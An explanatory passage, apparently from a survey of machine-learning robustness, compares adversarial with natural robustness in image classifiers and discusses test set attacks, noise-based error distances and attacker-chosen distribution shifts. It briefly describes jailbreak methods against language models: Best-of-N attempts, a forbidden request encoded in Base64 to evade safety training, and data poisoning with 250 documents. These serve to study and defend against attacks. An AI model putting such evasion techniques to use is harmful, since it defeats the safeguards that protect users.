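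Models that withstood artificial changes well had hardly any advantage on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with that to projected gradient descent attacks. These figures use averages over many corruptions or attacks. Some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better, but training on them produced little of it.

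Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 points to 7.5. One network trained on 300 million images had slightly less effective robustness than an ordinary model.

Two exceptions favour adversarial training. The first is video, where Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst frame among neighbouring frames that look alike to people, a small natural version of the worst-case loss. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But they had lower ordinary accuracy, and among models of one design, ResNet-50, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. The second exception is ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings,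 sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, on which one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without that training. So adversarial training can help with a natural shift, but success against attacks does not reliably predict which shifts it will help with.

### Larger datasets and larger models

Developers have since trained vision models on far more data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered pictures with random colour changes, geometric masks and inserted objects, and also used ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Their attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled images that a model mislabels after the change. With x images in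 the training set, the average rate roughly followed

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16·log₁₀(x)

Ten times as much data therefore went with a rate about 3.2 percentage points lower. But the models with more data were usually larger as well. When the researchers fitted the effects of data and model size together, ten times as much data went with a rate only 0.46 points lower, and ten times as many weights with a rate 12.5 points lower. The models also differed in design and in many other ways, so even the joint fit cannot establish how much either factor would help by itself. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% and was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but did not match it.

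Zimmerli and colleagues call all these changes attacks, but none of the changes used the gradients of the model under test, and the researchers acknowledge that gradient-based attacks might scale differently. Their results are therefore better evidence about distribution shift than about a determined attacker. They also found that, as with ImageNet-C, training on altered images protected against some new changes but not others. A network fine-tuned on images with geometric masks coped with masks in new shapes but not in new colours.

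### What an attacker can do with a rare failure

If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent or equally likely to work, and in Best-of-N jailbreaking each further attempt tended to help less.

If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, an honest user who sends 1,000 inputs will see about one failure. An attacker who finds the same failure can save the input and send it again. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the next 1,000 tries will all fail, and the 0.1% average no longer describes the attacker's results. The attacker can also publish the input for others to use, or try it on other models. In a poisoning attack, the attacker can create the failure in advance, as Souly and colleagues did with 250 documents.

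Gilmer and colleagues call the simplest version of this search a "test set attack". The attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Every classifier with imperfect clean accuracy is vulnerable, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes the search quicker. On the CIFAR-10 figures above, the attacker would need about 19 photographs on average to find an error in the ordinary network and about six in the adversarially trained one. Gilmer and colleagues also found users of a hot dog detection app doing this for fun, apparently without any expertise in machine learning. They posted pictures on Twitter of things that had fooled the app.

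The paper takes this to mean that anything that raises the ordinary error rate should count against a model's security, but one coauthor, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees in a passage of his own. He argues that the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. The images that the fast gradient sign method produces are an extremely small fraction of all possible images, so random testing would never find them, but an attacker can produce one on demand.

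Goodfellow recommends choosing a model according to how often one expects attacks. The CIFAR-10 figures can illustrate this. If a share q of inputs comes from an attacker as strong as AutoAttack, the two networks have equal overall accuracy when

94.85 × (1 − q) = 83.83 × (1 − q) + 46.34 × q

This gives q ≈ 0.19, so the adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes only if more than about 19% of inputs are attacks. If a mistake under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2.3%. A company that filters email might well see attacks at that rate, but someone sorting holiday photographs almost certainly won't.

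### Errors in noise as a sign of nearby adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argue against treating random and adversarial errors as separate problems. They consider the set of all images that a classifier gets wrong. Testing with noise measures how often a random step from a photograph lands in this set, and an attack measures how far away its nearest point is. If the boundary of the set is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, the first quantity determines the second:

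distance to the nearest error = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, μ is the error rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the guarantee for randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise typically changes it by 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change 24 times smaller than random noise that causes one 1% of the time.

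Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but when the researchers measured both quantities on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images came close to this formula. This suggests that adversarial examples are about as near as the networks' error rates in noise would predict. A theorem partly supports this for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy versions of an image, at least half of all the noisy versions lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem does not limit how far the clean image is from an error.

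The formula also shows why training on noise protects so little. If a developer cut the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error would grow only from 0.23 to 0.48. A distance of 1.0 would require an error rate of about 8 in 10²⁴, which is too low for random testing to confirm. Random and adversarial errors can need different defences and tests even when they belong to the same set.

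Testing accuracy in noise is still a useful quick check on a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only masked the gradient, and none improved accuracy in noise, so this test would have given early reason to doubt them. But the link between resisting attacks and handling noise or other corruptions has limits. Adversarial training on MNIST produced a network that resisted small changes without doing better in noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved average accuracy across the corruptions but lowered accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. The near-zero correlation on ImageNetV2 suggests that the link does not extend to ordinary new photographs.

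### Shifts that an attacker selects

An attacker can also use a distribution shift as the attack. In Wei and colleagues' example of mismatched generalization, the attacker writes a forbidden request in Base64, which makes it different from the requests in the model's safety training. The attacker has searched the possible shifts and picked one on which that training fails.

ImageNet-A, one of the test sets that Taori and colleagues used, does something similar with unaltered photographs. It includes only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A, so later models soon classified many of the images correctly. A fixed test set like this gets easier as models improve, but an attacker with access to a new model can select new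 images that it gets wrong.

Attackers who can make large changes to an input, or submit an entirely new one, may not need invisible changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that match each degree of freedom an attacker might have.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A given input with an undetectable change | None they found compelling |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
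| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Anything with the required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In many of these cases, a less noticeable change would help the attacker, for example by delaying discovery, but isn't essential. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with a strange border. The search for examples dates from 2018, before assistants that read pictures were common. If an attacker now alters a picture to misdirect such an assistant, it might matter that the user notices nothing.

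To show what a small perturbation budget leaves out, the researchers tested the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence for that dataset. When they changed only the background around each digit, without limiting the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They then drew a line at a random angle across each image, without using the network's weights or training data. People could still read the digits, but the researchers needed a median of only six queries to find a line that made the network fail.
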